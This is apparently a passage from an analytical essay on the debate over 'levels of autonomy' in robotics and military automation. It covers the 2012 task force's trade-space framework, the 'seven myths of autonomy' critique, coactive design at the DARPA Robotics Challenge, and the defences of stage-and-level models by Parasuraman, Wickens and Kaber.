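The task force introduces the five trade spaces in a short list, where the definitions of "impact" and "perspectives" appear to be swapped. The list defines "impact" as making information from distant and local perspectives visible, which the table that follows covers under "perspectives". It defines "perspectives" as the ability to understand the situation, but then describes a balance between concentrating action in one unit and distributing it across several, which the table covers under "impact". The longer discussion after the table matches the table, so the table is more reliable than the list on this point.

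An older set of names may explain the mistake. The framework diagram in Murphy's later slides has two sets of labels:

| Name in the 2012 table | Other label in the slides | Other description of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Ecology | Optimality and robustness |
| Plans | Cognizance | Efficiency and thoroughness |
| Perspectives | Perspicuity | Distant and local perspective |
| Impact | Effectivity | Concentrated and distributed |
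| Responsibility | Responsibility | Acute and chronic goals |

Traces of this second set survive in the 2012 text. The discussion of fitness refers to "a balanced fitness for the ecology", and the discussion of perspectives refers to "the perspicuity trade space". In Murphy's diagram, perspicuity comes just before effectivity. The 2012 list defines those two ideas in the same order but calls them "impact" and "perspectives". Somebody probably replaced the technical labels with plainer ones late in the drafting and swapped two of them.

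The task force's trade spaces are very likely a simplified version of the five fundamental trade-offs in *Beyond Simon's Slice* (Hoffman and Woods, 2011). Those trade-offs limit the performance of every "macrocognitive work system", meaning an adaptive system in which people and intelligent machines depend on each other almost continuously as they make sense of events, replan, look ahead and coordinate. David Woods sat on the task force, and his co-author, Robert Hoffman, worked at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. The task force also lists five trade-offs, and its technical labels use the paper's unusual vocabulary. The paper appeared in November 2011, a month after the task force stopped gathering information and eight months before its report.

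Hoffman and Woods were looking for laws of cognitive work. They treat the trade-offs as boundary conditions and use them to organise known generalisations about how human work systems perform. The task force used them as headings for a design review. A designer can learn from a law of this type that no system can maximise both optimality and resilience, but the law doesn't determine how much of each a particular drone should have.

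### The Surfside drone flights

Murphy, who studies robots in disasters, has since applied the framework to a nonmilitary case, the response to the 2021 collapse of Champlain Towers South, an apartment building in Surfside, Florida. Squads from several agencies, including fire and police departments, made about 600 drone flights there, day and night.

Murphy sorts the flights by four purposes: giving responders a live local view, mapping the site, recording the structure for forensic analysis, and informing the public. Only the mapping drones flew autonomously. For the other three purposes, people used the drones as a remote presence, looking at the site through the aircraft. The purposes did not account for equal numbers of flights, so this does not mean that a quarter of the flights were autonomous.

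Even on the mapping missions, where the drones flew the pattern by themselves, people had to process the data by hand afterward. Murphy concludes that flying was the easy part and that preparing the data for rapid distribution and sharing was hard. Similarly, the Predator collected more video than analysts could readily turn into something a soldier could use. More autonomy in the aircraft would have helped little in either case.

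Murphy also explains why the squads did not use an American drone she calls only "model X", which had the most advanced autonomous obstacle avoidance. The squads chose their own equipment and preferred general-purpose drones that worked indoors and outdoors, by day and by night. They wanted aircraft that were reliable, easy to carry, easy to recharge and cheap enough to lose, and the drones that met these requirements happened to be Chinese. In her words, model X would "optimize a capability but not the system". This is a clear example of the fitness trade-off between a specialised strength and usefulness in many conditions.

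Surfside is a good illustration of the framework but a weak test of it, because the task force's co-chair applied it after the event and the squads had made sensible choices without it. A list of functions with a level for each would also have revealed the bottleneck, which was that people processed the data by hand, provided that somebody put data processing on the list. The echelon view makes that more likely, because the designer has to consider users beyond the pilot. A level for the drone alone would have missed the bottleneck. Murphy claims only that design and evaluation need a systems framework that takes account of cognitive work, and that the one from 2012 is a "good start".

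### Measures, thresholds and rules

In places, the task force offered the framework as a "candidate", a point of departure for others to refine. Yet its main recommendation was that the department "embrace" the framework, and it wanted every autonomous systems programme to adopt it. The same request appears in the two covering letters without the word "candidate". The task force was asking the department to replace a flawed but established vocabulary with a draft that nobody had yet tried on a programme from start to finish.

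The largest gap in the draft is measurement. The framework asks designers to make trade-offs explicit, but none of the five trade spaces has a unit, a scale or a threshold. The task force treats "occasional surprising breakdowns" as a warning sign but does not say how many are too many, or how large a staff is too large. It knew about the gap, and says a balanced design requires a formal measure of brittleness. It also asks for measures and models that developers could use early in a project and again during testing. Murphy and Shields likewise recommend "new methods for quantifying design trades, cost of coordination, and resilience".

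The task force wanted the framework to change how the department tests autonomous systems, and each view suggests a type of test. Testers would check whether people and machines can coordinate across roles and echelons, whether they can adapt together as a mission unfolds, and whether the warning signs of brittleness or data overload appear. They could observe much of this without a numerical limit, but they could not fail a system for brittleness unless somebody had first said how much was acceptable. Many of the warning signs also appear only after a service has begun to use the system, when changing the design is expensive.

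Nor does the framework contain a rule for settling a trade-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a designer has two planning programs. Program A completes 95% of missions in expected conditions and 20% in unexpected ones. Program B completes 85% and 70%. If *p* is the share of missions that meet unexpected conditions, the overall completion rates are:

- Program A: 0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.20*p* = 0.95 − 0.75*p*
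- Program B: 0.85(1 − *p*) + 0.70*p* = 0.85 − 0.15*p*

The two rates are equal when 0.10 = 0.60*p*, so *p* is one sixth. Program B completes more missions if more than one in six meets unexpected conditions, and program A completes more if fewer do. The fitness trade space includes resilience as something for the designer to consider, but it does not lead to this answer or identify the facts needed to reach it.

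In the task force's defence, the calculation is much harder in a real programme than on paper. Nobody knows *p* well, because unexpected conditions are largely those that designers failed to list. Failures also differ in severity, and losing an aircraft is worse than an hour of blurred video. A general rule might seem more precise than it is. Even so, the framework could have required designers to record their estimate of *p* and their reasons for it, so that reviewers could dispute it and later compare it with experience.

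The framework has no measures or rules, so it works as a checklist. A checklist can still help, because a reviewer who asks what the drone will do when the wind changes may prevent an accident without calculating anything. But a contractor could easily fill in all three views, describe every trade-off as "balanced" and build the same aircraft as before.

*Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of planning software for underwater and aerial vehicles, quotes the task force's recommendation to replace levels with the framework. It uses the passage as evidence that existing measures of autonomy are unreliable and miss the collaboration between people and machines, so it draws more on the task force's criticism than on its proposal.

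Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, come closer to offering a practical tool. They work in the same research tradition as Woods and observe that its theories often stay in academic literature, out of reach of the people who design and install the technology. From a review of 120 articles, they developed 14 rules of thumb, grouped under event detection, sensemaking, adaptability, shifts of perspective and coordination. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs. After revisions, another 13 practitioners each evaluated two technologies, scoring them on every rule from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied") and explaining each score in writing.

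Some of the rules give practical advice on problems that are only identified in the trade-space view. To counter data overload, Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a display show present information beside past values and future expectations. A marathon runner's low resting heart rate can set off a hospital alarm all day, but a nurse who can also see the patient's usual rate will know that the alarm's threshold is wrong. The ratings reflect the scorer's judgment of how well a design follows such advice, but they do not measure how much optimality the design has given up for resilience or whether the trade was worthwhile.

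## The "myths of autonomy" critique

Within a year of the report's release, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, turned its complaints about levels into a general critique of how engineers think about autonomy. They name the report as their immediate reason for writing. Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Matthew Johnson worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Their co-author was David Woods, who had sat on the task force. The myths, slightly reworded, are:

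1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a useful scientific basis for development roadmaps.
3. Autonomy is a widget.
4. Autonomous systems are autonomous.
5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to collaborate with people.
6. As machines become more autonomous, they simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The authors rely heavily on the task force's report for myths 2, 3 and 4, and quote it at length. Myths 5 to 7 concern the hope of replacing people. The authors answer that automating part of a job changes the rest of it. A household robot may do chores by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, watch its progress and correct it. Most of the new points about levels appear under myths 1 and 2.

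### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

In everyday use, "autonomous" can mean self-sufficient, like a person who can live without help, or self-directed, like a region that governs itself. A machine's self-sufficiency is what it can do without help, and its self-directedness is what people allow it to do without asking. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other.

Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two qualities against each other and name a problem for each corner of the diagram:

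| Self-sufficiency | Self-directedness | Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Burden | People have to do or direct most of the work. |
| Low | High | Over-trust | The machine acts freely in situations it cannot handle. |
| High | Low | Under-reliance | The machine could do the job, but people or rules prevent it. |
| High | High | Not well understood | The machine is capable and free to act, but people cannot tell what it is doing or will do next. |

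Their example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers. NASA did not fully trust the rovers' ability to act by themselves, and mistakes would have been costly, so a large team of engineers micromanaged them.

The term "under-reliance" implies an error, but this may not have been one. If letting a rover drive itself saved one day of work but carried a one in 1,000 chance of losing the rover, the expected loss would be a thousandth of the rover's remaining working days. The drive would be worthwhile only if the rover had fewer than 1,000 working days left. The authors give no such figures, so it is unclear whether the caution was justified.

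The high-high corner is the most original part of the diagram, because a programme that pursued higher levels would expect to succeed there. For example, a drone that loses its radio link while watching a road can find its way home and has permission to go. But if the team leader cannot tell why it left or whether it will come back, the team still has a problem. Woods calls such machines "strong silent automation". The remedy is better communication, which more ability or permission will not provide.

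The diagram also repairs a weakness in the task force's causal claim, which blamed levels for too much autonomy in some places and too little in others. If the diagram is right, over-trust should appear where permission exceeds ability, and under-reliance where permission falls short of ability. Testing this would require measuring a machine's ability before anything went wrong, and the article does not offer a way to do that. Without such a measure, every accident would count as proof of over-trust.

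The diagram still has two ordered scales, one for ability and one for permission. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels mostly grade permission, so their list could serve as the diagram's vertical axis. The argument rules out using a single number for both ability and permission.

### Seven further objections

Under myth 2, the authors add seven objections to the ones they quote from the task force:

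1. Levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning, deciding and acting, as if a machine could take over each in the same way.
2. Levels are not consistently ordinal. It is not always clear which of two arrangements is the higher.
3. Autonomy is relative to context, so designers cannot automate a function well without understanding the task and its goals.
4. Levels encourage people to oversimplify, for example by treating simultaneous activities as a sequence.
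5. Levels concern the division of work and neglect teamwork, in which members support one another.
6. Levels are not "human-centred". Designers have to add separately the requirement that people can use, understand and observe the machine.
7. Levels give designers too little guidance on turning an analysis of the work into software.

The second objection is the most damaging, because a level scale that does not put things in order fails at its main purpose. The paper gives no example of two arrangements that resist ranking, but one is easy to construct. Planner X offers the operator three routes and flies whichever one the operator picks. Planner Y picks the route itself, but the operator has to fly it. On the 1978 list, X is at about level 2 and Y at level 4, because the list ranks arrangements by who chooses. Someone who wanted to reduce the operator's workload would rank X higher, because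 X does all the flying. The ranking therefore depends on which part of the work matters. Separate scales for choosing and for acting, of the kind Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan proposed in 2000, would solve the problem in this case.

The fourth objection largely repeats the task force's argument. The last three are weaker because they concern only what levels leave out. A list of blood types does not tell a surgeon how to operate, but hospitals still need it. These objections do count against using a level scale as a design method, and they put some pressure on the critics to produce a better one.

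### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers such a method. It starts from interdependence, defined as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is "hard" if a party can't do the task without help, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move something heavier. It is "soft" if help is useful but not required, as when a walker's companion says "watch your step". Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft dependencies often separate great teams from good ones.

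A relationship that solves one problem can create another. A guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner then has to direct the dog. Automating a function can likewise create new work, so designers have to consider that as well as the work it removes.

The method's main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks a job into small tasks and lists the capacities that each requires, such as sensing an object or deciding what it is. Next come the possible arrangements of roles, each with one performer and one or more supporters. The designer then colours every cell. The colours have different meanings for the two roles:

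| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a robot from a 2001 thesis by T. W. Fong. The robot can avoid obstacles but does not always judge correctly whether it can drive through one, so its cell for that judgment is yellow. A remote operator could improve the judgment, so the operator's cell is yellow too. If the designer decides to support this relationship, the operator must be able to see the obstacle, the operator's answer must change what the robot does, and the robot must reliably ask before proceeding. Johnson and colleagues call these qualities observability, directability and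 predictability. Fong met the requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

In this example, a level would show who makes the decision, but the programmer would learn from the table, not the level, that the screen needs a picture of the obstacle. This is good support for the objection about guidance.

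The table still uses grading, however, because the performer's colours form a four-step scale of self-sufficiency, which the designer applies to one capacity at a time. The method also becomes laborious as teams grow. If each of *n* roles can perform a task while all the others support it, there are *n* arrangements with *n* columns each, or *n*² columns. A robot and an operator need four columns, but ten roles around a drone patrol would need 100, unless the designer discarded most of the arrangements early. The table also shows which relationships are possible, but not which are worth the money. Johnson and colleagues expect the choice of mechanisms to remain "more of an art than a science".

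### The Robotics Challenge

IHMC used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, the opening phase of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries each remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, Atlas. The robot had three tasks, which were to cross rough ground, to connect a hose to a spigot and turn a valve, and to get into a car, drive it and get out. Each team faced five versions of each task, with 30 minutes per attempt and a communications delay of at least half a second. DARPA limited bandwidth to encourage autonomy, but IHMC accepted a penalty for using more bandwidth so that the operator could be more involved.

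For picking up the hose, the team's analysis led to quite different solutions for different capacities:

| Capacity | Robot | Operator | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Could not do it | Could do it easily | A virtual hose that the operator dragged into position on the screen |
| Place the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Ways for either to try, including a virtual arm that turned red when a position was out of reach |
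| Verify the grasp | Could not do it | Could do it with a good view | A three-dimensional display that the operator could turn to any angle |
| Carry out each footstep | Had to do it alone | Could contribute little because of the delay | A reliable walking program |

The team first tried to automate the grasping and lifting completely by replaying a recorded sequence of actions. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its grasp and the recording gave the operator no chance to do so. The next version paused after each step, but if a step failed, the operator had to abandon the sequence and make another. In the final version, the operator could preview, change, repeat or skip any step.

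In the competition, the team used 50 scripts over five hose runs, an average of ten per run. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight failures. At that rate, if failures were independent, a system that could not recover would have completed a ten-script run only about 17% of the time (0.84¹⁰). The operator gave 99% of the arm commands through the virtual arm and the rest by controlling individual joints, but three of the five runs would have failed without those joint commands.

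IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. This is weak evidence for coactive design, since the teams also had different programmers and walking software, and no team used the same software with a level scale for comparison. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without their method. The history of the scripts is better evidence because it compares three designs for one task within one team, although the authors do not count the early failures.

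The finals, with real robots, took place in June 2015. Team KAIST won and IHMC came second, according to The Robot Report, which described IHMC's approach as a "sliding scale of autonomy". This description used the language of levels, although IHMC's method was intended to replace them. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) note in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team finished first or second in all three phases. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the results do not separate the effect of the design method from that of the team's other strengths.

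Others reached similar conclusions about teamwork. Brett Kennedy of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told Computerworld, in *Separating science fact from science fiction robotics video*, that his team had shifted work from the robot to the operator to save time. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, studied 20 of the 23 finalists and concluded that balancing the operator's capabilities with the robot's was among the features that helped performance. This finding is a correlation across a small number of teams, but the researchers did not belong to IHMC.

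*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, including members of a rival team, reports that no robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled and that the leading Atlas teams used autonomy in surprisingly similar ways. Operators on each of the top six teams made major errors that caused a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Operators were responsible for the robots' successes, but also for many of their failures. Atkeson and colleagues therefore wanted interfaces with as few options as possible, ideally a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. IHMC's experience supports keeping some rarely used options, because one of them, the joint controls, saved three runs.

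Atkeson and colleagues also report that operators wanted to control their robots at several levels, from moving single joints to choosing whole tasks, and to switch quickly among them. Levels were evidently useful as a set of options for one operator. The competition supports designing for people and robots together, but it provides very little evidence about whether level scales do harm.

### Mindell's history and the procurement myths

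In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), David Mindell argues from history against making full autonomy the goal of robotics. Mindell is a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Sheridan and Verplank drew up their list, and like them he worked on undersea robots. He describes three myths, which a review of the book quotes. The myth of linear progress is that technology develops from direct human involvement to remote presence and then to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one for one. The myth of full autonomy is that robots can operate entirely on their own.

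The task force rejected levels as a roadmap but still placed autonomy on a continuum. Mindell goes further by calling linear progress a myth and denying that automation is advancing toward full autonomy at all. When his book was released, he told Robohub in *Should cars be fully driverless* that he based his case on 40 years of examples, not first principles. He expected technology to reduce drivers' work gradually, without total automation as the natural end point.

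Mindell's choice of examples may have helped his argument. Publishers Weekly's review of *Our Robots, Ourselves* lists deep-sea submersibles, aircraft, Predator drones and Mars rovers, and describes the rovers as feeling like extensions of the geologists' bodies. Geologists want to explore Mars, so a machine that gives them a sense of presence serves its purpose, but few people want that sense of presence in a warehouse. Bradshaw and colleagues saw the same close control of the rovers as a failure to use what the machines could do, which shows how much the judgment depends on the purpose.

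In a later interview, Robohub's *On the future of human centered robotics*, Mindell called people, robots and infrastructure interdependent and pointed out that drones need hundreds of people to operate them. He has a commercial interest in this view because he founded a company whose technology is meant to help robots work among people. But he is outside the IHMC group and argues from different material, so his agreement gives their view some independent support.

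In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2018), Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues address the critique to the people who buy military equipment. They dispute the beliefs that automation reduces staffing, training needs and errors. When a machine takes over a task, they argue, its operators have to monitor it and coordinate with it, and they need training to a high level of proficiency.

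This critique conflicts with the task force's expectation that more automation would save money and reduce the number of drone operators needed. Both positions can be right if automation reduces work at one post but adds it at another. Automatic landing may remove a pilot's task while extra flights produce more video for analysts. But then the claim that "automation reduces manpower needs" has to be checked for each system, and calling it a myth goes too far. Bradshaw and colleagues had put it more carefully in 2013, writing that more autonomy requires different expertise and "not always fewer humans".

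The task force's discussion of levels lacked this emphasis on training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist and one of the 2018 authors, had spent decades studying the Patriot missile system. Breaking Defense quotes his warning that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A designer may build a function at level 5, where the computer waits for human approval, but if the crew approve everything without understanding it, the function operates at a much higher level in practice. The specified level therefore describes how the crew are meant to use the system, and cutting a training course can change how they actually use it.

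Training also has limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to excessive trust in automation even among highly trained pilots. A buyer who paid for more training but accepted a confusing display would solve only part of the problem.

### Shared authors and strict definitions

Woods helped produce both the 2013 article and the task force's findings, so the article does not independently confirm them. He had also written *Beyond Simon's Slice*, the likely source of the task force's trade-offs, with Hoffman. The article says that the task force's retired officers, technologists and academics unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems. It does not mention that one of those academics co-wrote it, so a reader could easily think that two separate groups had reached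 the same conclusion.

The overlap continues in later work. Johnson and Hoffman both co-wrote the 2018 article. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) uses Patriot friendly-fire incidents as its case study. The 2013 article's comparison of automation's promised benefits with people's actual experience comes from a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings, and Sarter also co-wrote the 2018 article. Because of this overlap, the four or five publications provide less support for the claims than their number suggests, though the overlap doesn't make the claims wrong.

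Some of the myths are also easy to refute because of how the authors word them. They argue that autonomous systems are not autonomous because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. That is true, but few engineers who call a drone autonomous mean that it can do tasks unrelated to its purpose. The authors credit even a thermostat with an "admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness within its narrow job. The University of Colorado's *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a web page that summarises the article, rewords myth 4 as the belief that autonomous systems are *fully* autonomous. Adding "fully" makes the myth clearer, but fewer people believe that version.

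Mindell's claim that full autonomy is a myth has the same weakness. A taxi that drove all day with nobody at the wheel would not refute it, because people would still have chosen the streets, written the rules and maintained the car. If no possible machine could count as fully autonomous, the claim is true by definition and gives a designer no reason to keep a driver.

Level scales can also allow for continued human involvement. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the National Defense University, proposes a scale for military artificial intelligence in which level 5 is "High Autonomy Systems". As autonomy rises on this scale, human judgment moves from the moment of action into design and policy. Human judgment remains even at the top of the scale, so the scale does not depend on myth 4.

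Myth 7 contains the word "always", so a single counterexample refutes it. It is more useful to ask when a job should involve people as little as possible. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimal human involvement can be right for some industrial manufacturing. They also describe NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing spacecraft so distant that signals from Earth would arrive too late for urgent problems. But they argue that nearly all of the most challenging deployments up to 2013, including military drones and disaster robots, gave people crucial roles.

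That reply combines two arguments. The first is that machines were too limited in their reasoning and adaptability to manage without people, and the authors expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future. Machines have become far more general since 2013, which weakens this argument. The second is that people's work with the machine is part of the mission itself. For example, a commander who has to decide which road matters most will need to understand and redirect a drone. This argument applies however capable machines become, but only where people still have such decisions to make.

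### Restatements and replies since 2024

Writers outside the IHMC group have since restated parts of the critique. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), a review of existing scales, finds that all of them implicitly assume that the machine will replace the human in everything except possibly oversight. It also points to a separate scale of "readiness levels", which grades a system's technical maturity and leaves the roles of human and machine to an autonomy scale. Separating the two would address much of the task force's complaint about roadmaps, because planners could base milestones on readiness levels and use autonomy levels only for description.

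Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) reviews a book by Anthony King, who interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military technology sectors. King argues that hopes and fears about full autonomy distract from the gradual automation of military organisations. His position is close to Mindell's, and his interviews add new evidence from inside the institutions.

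*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a different explanation for poor military automation. Confusing interfaces and accidents become more likely if developers hear from operators only during final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. This process could produce a bad system even if everyone involved rejected all seven myths. Correcting buyers' beliefs, as Hoffman and colleagues recommended in 2018, might therefore achieve little unless buyers also consulted operators earlier.

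*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) questions the teamwork alternative, arguing that research should not treat collaboration with artificial intelligence as an imitation of human teams. This objection applies less to Bradshaw and colleagues than to looser talk of robot "teammates", because they describe people and machines as different kinds of entity and look for ways each depends on the other.

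Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, replies to the 2013 article, which he reads as calling discrete levels meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. He answers that the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous systems already establishes levels. That distinction does give at least two ordered levels, but it does not show that finer ones are useful. Pittman also proposes a way to estimate a machine's level by watching it. An observer would record its actions, compare them with a table of human actions, and count the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. The count would give a minimum level from 1 to 5. He presents no trial of the measure, and an obvious problem is that a remote-controlled drone with an eccentric pilot could score higher than an autonomous one that flew like a person.

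Designers of level scales for AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user) have adopted something like the distinction between ability and permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. In its running example, the developer varies how much the user is involved but keeps the agent's model, tools and surroundings the same. In the terms of the 2013 diagram, this changes the agent's self-directedness but not its self-sufficiency.

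This removes one confusion that Bradshaw and colleagues complained about, but only for people who use the same scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes three competing ways to assign levels, based on the tasks an agent can perform, the agent's role or the user's role. A level 2 agent on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale can carry out a range of automated tasks, while one on the scale by Morris and colleagues is a "consultant" that takes on a substantive role only when a human calls on it.

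## The case for keeping levels

Most researchers who defend levels favor a different kind of scale from the one the task force attacked. They grade functions, or parts of functions, and accept that the grades can change during a mission. They mainly argue that anyone who builds a machine to share work with people has to decide how much of each job the machine will do. A level scale lets designers state that decision and, the defenders hope, estimate its effect on the people.

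### A level for each stage

The most influential version of this idea, the 2000 model by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, was 12 years old when the task force reported. It starts from a rough account of how anyone does a task. A person takes in information, works out what it means, chooses an action and carries it out. A machine can help at each of these stages, by any amount from nothing to everything, so Parasuraman and colleagues grade each stage separately. For two functions of the drone watching a road, the grades might be:

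| Function | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | High: the computer collects weather reports. | High: it predicts where the storm will be. | Middle: it proposes a route for approval. | High: it flies the approved route. |
| Target identification | Middle: the camera follows the road once an analyst has pointed it. | Low: software marks moving objects. | None: the analyst judges what the truck is. | None: the analyst reports it. |

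The four grades show the software's help in noticing things, which a single level of 1 for target identification hid. For replanning after the radio link fails, the designer can write a second row in which the computer chooses the route alone. In the earlier notation, *a*(*f*, *t*) now has four components instead of one, and nothing in steps 1 to 6 of the task force's argument counts against this change.

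Parasuraman and colleagues also meant the model to guide design, as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and asks how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, skill and trust. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Suppose operators who only approve routes soon stop checking them. If a bad route could destroy the drone, the designer might have the computer offer three routes, so that the operator has to compare them. The designer might let the computer choose if a bad route would only waste fuel.

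The model does not treat people and machines as interchangeable, though one of the critics' main charges is that levels do. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Bradshaw and colleagues made almost the same point 13 years later to rebut one of the myths they described.

The extra detail causes two problems. The stages overlap in real work, so deciding that a moving object is a truck could count as analysis or as a choice. The number of possible profiles also grows quickly. Even with only three grades per stage, one function has 81 profiles and four functions have about 43 million combinations. This hardly matters to a designer, who needs only the combination for one drone, but a researcher who wants to say how people fare as automation increases has to put the profiles in order.

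Wickens and others therefore combine stage and level into a single "degree of automation", which is higher if a machine does more within a stage or takes over later stages. For a single task, this brings back part of the problem that the separate grades had removed. For example, ranking the earlier planners X and Y would require a rule for how much choosing a route counts relative to flying it.

### Kaber and his commentators

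In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the question. David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment on levels with Mica Endsley, wrote the lead article, and other specialists responded. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber began with the complaints against levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome or address the right design question. He conceded that the experiments had produced inconsistent results. He proposed describing each level more fully, covering how people respond to it as well as who does what.

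Kaber's example was the scale for automated cars from SAE, the automotive engineers' society. At its level 3, "conditional automation", the car drives itself in certain conditions and the person takes over when asked. Kaber would have the driver do more at this level, including navigating and watching the road. In a later set of slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he described a danger he saw in automating cars step by step. Drivers let the car handle small, frequent hazards, so they get less practice, yet they remain responsible for the rare and serious ones. They may lose the skill to handle moderate hazards faster than engineers can automate that task.

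An entry that reads only "the driver takes over when asked" leaves this out. A fuller entry would include a warning for the designer, but writing one requires knowing how drivers respond. Kaber's proposal therefore turns a description into a prediction, which needs much more evidence.

Kaber reports that Endsley found levels useful but also wanted a model that covered a broader range of design factors, including the interface. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley illustrates the choice of level with a diagram that has functions along one side and levels along the other. The levels run from fully manual, through aids for acting and deciding, to full automation, and she adds the question of when each applies. A designer who filled in such a diagram would be doing much of what the task force asked for under "function allocation".

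Wickens (2017) stands by the 2000 model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that both simplifying and elaborating it can meet some of Kaber's concerns. The core of the model is a trade-off: a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works but makes matters worse when it fails. Wickens (2020) later defended this trade-off in *Human Factors*, using the example of software that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. If the trade-off holds, designers can learn something from it that they can't learn from a list of functions.

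Christopher Miller objected that dividing a complex problem into levels can bring out some causes and effects but loses details that a designer of the interaction needs. Suppose two drones both wait for approval before changing route. One shows a map, gives its reasons and allows the operator two minutes to respond. The other shows a yes-or-no box for five seconds. Both are at level 5, but the second operator hardly decides anything. This is a better objection than the task force's complaint about discrete levels of intelligence, but dividing level 5 into ten smaller levels would not help unless the new levels took account of time and display.

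Sheridan, who invented the ten levels, wrote that making a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective", and he expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. Canellas and Haga report that he also singled out the American road-safety regulator's categories for automated cars as levels that did not suit their context. His doubt about a science of function allocation also applies to the task force's framework, because the task force hoped for formal measures of brittleness and resilience.

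Other contributors wanted to add to levels or bypass them. Mary Cummings saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems. Neelam Naikar pointed out that levels record who does a job but not who else could do it, which matters when an analyst is overloaded and a colleague or the software could take over. Johnson and colleagues proposed coactive design.

In his 2019 slides, Kaber, who wrote the lead article, matches most of these proposals to phases of a project. He puts levels first, when a designer is sketching which allocations are feasible, and his own fuller descriptions next, in detailed design. He has coactive design, the critics' method, running from detailed design through testing into operation, which is more phases than he gives his own method.

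### The case for discarding levels

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning reject that compromise. Over 20 years of realistic simulator studies of people controlling complex industrial processes, they had found human factors models of little use in predicting how the operators would perform. They accept most of Kaber's concessions but not his remedy, because finer levels would need even more data on human performance. They quote a 1985 warning that such data "probably never will" exist. They want researchers to build prototypes, test them in realistic settings and draw principles from the results.

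Their best argument is about moving from one scale to several. Giving each stage or function its own level, and letting the levels change with circumstances, makes the description more accurate. But as the descriptions multiply, each comes closer to fitting only one system, so researchers have less to tell the designer of the next one. The drone's 43 million combinations are an example. "Degree of automation" is an attempt to avoid this problem, but it has the ranking problem described above.

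According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argued for keeping levels anyway because they are convenient and researchers have nothing better to offer. They reply that a tool that predicts poorly is not convenient in safety-critical design, and that the lack of a substitute is no reason to keep a failed theory. Their reply is strong if levels mislead designers about how operators will behave, but weaker if levels are only imprecise, because a rough guide is better than none. There was little evidence either way about experts, since only four of the 18 studies in the main statistical review used anyone but students.

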